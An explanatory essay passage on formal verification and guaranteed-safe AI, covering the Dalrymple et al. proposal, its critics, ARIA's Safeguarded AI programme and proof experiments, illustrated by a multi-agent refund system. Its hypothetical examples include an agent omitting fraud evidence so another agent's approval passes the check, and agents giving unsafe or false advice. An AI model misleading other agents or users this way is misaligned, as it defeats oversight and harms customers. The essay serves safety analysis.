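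Withholding payments can also cause harm. If the approver rejects every claim written in poor English, customers lose money they are owed. The refund rule restricts only outgoing payments, so the company's compliance record shows no violation.

Some harm involves no action that can be checked. The reader might tell a customer that it is safe to keep using a heater that smells of burning. It might also wrongly tell a customer that the deadline for a claim has passed, so the customer gives up and no agent calls the payment tool.

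Agents can mislead each other in the same way. Suppose the reader summarises a suspicious claim for the approver but leaves out the evidence of fraud, and the approver approves it. The log now contains a genuine approval from the right account for the right amount, so the payer's check passes.

Kekatos and colleagues tested their general rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, and they also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records were harmful because of their content, such as misinformation, unsafe advice or private information, and the sequence of actions gave little sign of that harm. Moon and Varshney likewise exclude truthfulness, deception and persuasion from their guarantee.

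The company could treat sending a message as an action. Software could then check the recipient and attachments, but not whether the advice about the heater is right. For safety questions, the company could limit the reader to prewritten answers. That would be a sensible precaution for heaters, but the company can't write an answer in advance for every question.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) discuss the same difficulty in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so stating this requirement formally would require a very detailed world model. For the heater, that model would have to cover the fault, the wiring and what the customer does next. They nevertheless argue that researchers should try to build such models for many uses of AI, and this has led to a wider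 dispute about what anyone can prove.

### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

A guardrail on the payer restricts actions, while Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove limits on the consequences of actions. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to prove that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

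The refund company can already prove that its software sends no large refund without a recorded approval. Under the more ambitious approach, it might try to prove that fewer than one customer in 10,000 loses money they are owed. That proof would require a model of customers, couriers and banks as well as the company's own software.

The main argument for this approach is that testing can't cover every situation. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

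### Doubts about the world model

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers who used formal verification on the Perseverance Mars lander's software proved that certain bugs would not cause a failure, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

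Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A simulation would also need accurate data about that person's body. Misinformation raises another problem, because a chatbot's developer can't know who will eventually read an answer, and so can't know whose mind to model.

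In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the British programme, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her central reply is that a model can be useful without being exact, but it must be *sound*, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature.

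Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly. Their model would not predict what a person will do. It would include a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to show that the specification holds for every one of them. They also suggest including the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with this probability:

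```
P(specification holds)  ≥  (1 − ε)^n
```

Suppose each refund is one step and ε is 1 in 10,000. The guarantee is then at least 90% for 1,000 refunds but only 37% for 10,000. ε is also hard to estimate, and an attacker will look for the cases where the model is wrong.

In the refund example, a model that lets customers write anything is sound. With this model, the company can prove that no large refund goes out without an approval. It can't prove that every refund goes to an honest customer, because a liar may send the same messages. Allowing more possibilities is an easy way to make a model sound, but it may reduce what anyone can prove.

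Hatfield-Dodds argues this point in a comment on Ammann's article, dismissing the idea that sound models of this kind could support substantial safety guarantees and complaining that the field had no working demonstration. Another commenter replied that the original paper was less than a year old at the time.

A second objection in Hatfield-Dodds's comment seems weaker. Ammann proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if events depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds replies that nobody would need a monitor if they really had a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to check whether the model still fits.

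### Where the two sides agree

Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. It suits electricity grids and supply chains better, because people understand how these work. Hatfield-Dodds accepts that formal verification is useful alongside other methods. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how far it can extend beyond well-understood engineered systems.

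Ammann wants the approach to cover AI systems that can manipulate their users, and a commenter asks how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology. The article offers a way to avoid needing one when a task has exactly one correct solution. The AI system must prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. It can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information and leaves little room for manipulation. The refund reader could not work this way, because no reply to a customer has a uniquely correct wording.

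Some advocates also want proof that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce a dangerous virus, which Hatfield-Dodds considers far beyond current biology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe paper, answers that a board of experts could approve a list of safe sequences and the machine would refuse everything else, so it wouldn't need to work out what is dangerous. This is much more feasible, and it is essentially an ordinary guardrail. The proof would show only that the machine makes nothing outside the list, so safety would still depend on the board approving the right sequences.

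### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on this line of research, according to its page *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits. A demonstration in a field such as electricity supply would help persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

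The programme has since dropped its plan to fund a team to train specialised AI models for the work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. The programme would instead build a broader set of tools, including some for auditing multi-agent systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power and water systems.

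The second version of the programme's plan (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026) moves the £18 million once meant for training models into the tools. Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and the programme now aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Work on physical systems continues, and Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes projects with companies in chemical and pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

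Starting with software is reasonable because the critics' objections are weakest there. A program already consists of symbols with defined meanings, so a model of it can be very accurate. An earlier American programme, HACMS, put formally verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attacks by testers.

Verified software would also help the refund company. If the payment service and the monitor were proven correct, an attacker would find it harder to get around them, and the company could be more confident that every payment goes through the check. The proofs would not ensure that the approval records are accurate or that the refund policy is sound.

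### What cheaper proofs change

Formal verification used to require years of specialist work, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system. By late 2026, AI systems can write long machine-checked proofs, so the effort required is becoming a much weaker reason to leave important software unverified. People can use these proofs without trusting the AI system that wrote them, because a small, trusted program can check them.

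In Moon and Varshney's small PocketFlow example, Claude models wrote the specifications, formal models and proofs for two agents over four runs, each using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny accepted all the final proofs and took less than three seconds for each path through the software.

One of the accepted proofs gave no protection against the effect that mattered. The second agent retrieved documents, and the researchers' template for safety properties had no field for the effect it needed to control. When the language model could see the agent's code, it left the closest field empty. The refund company would have the same problem if it proved this statement about a list of payments to which its software never added anything:

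```
for every payment p in the list:  Approved(p)
```

The statement is true of an empty list, so a verifier would accept it even while unapproved refunds went out. The empty specification also passed all three of Moon and Varshney's extra tests for poor specifications. When they hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property, the model fitted the effect into the template under another name, and the proof then covered it. They propose another test to check that each safety condition applies to something that can happen.

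This test would detect an empty condition but not one that covers the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues warn that translations from ordinary language into logic usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning, so proofs built on them can give false assurance. The ambiguity of "over $500" is a simple example. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions, and in Ammann's plan these are the parts that people need to audit most carefully.

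In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help much more with proving than with modelling and specification, where major help might require superhuman AI. That now looks too pessimistic about drafting specifications, which language models already do. They can also search a specification for surprising consequences. For example, a model could show the refund manager the case of the 40 accounts, so that the manager can decide whether the policy should allow it.

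The manager would still have to decide, and others might disagree. A customer may think a wrongly rejected claim is as serious as a wrongly paid one, while the company may count only the money it loses. Ammann's plan lists this as an open problem and includes a search for fair ways to combine the views of the people a specification affects.
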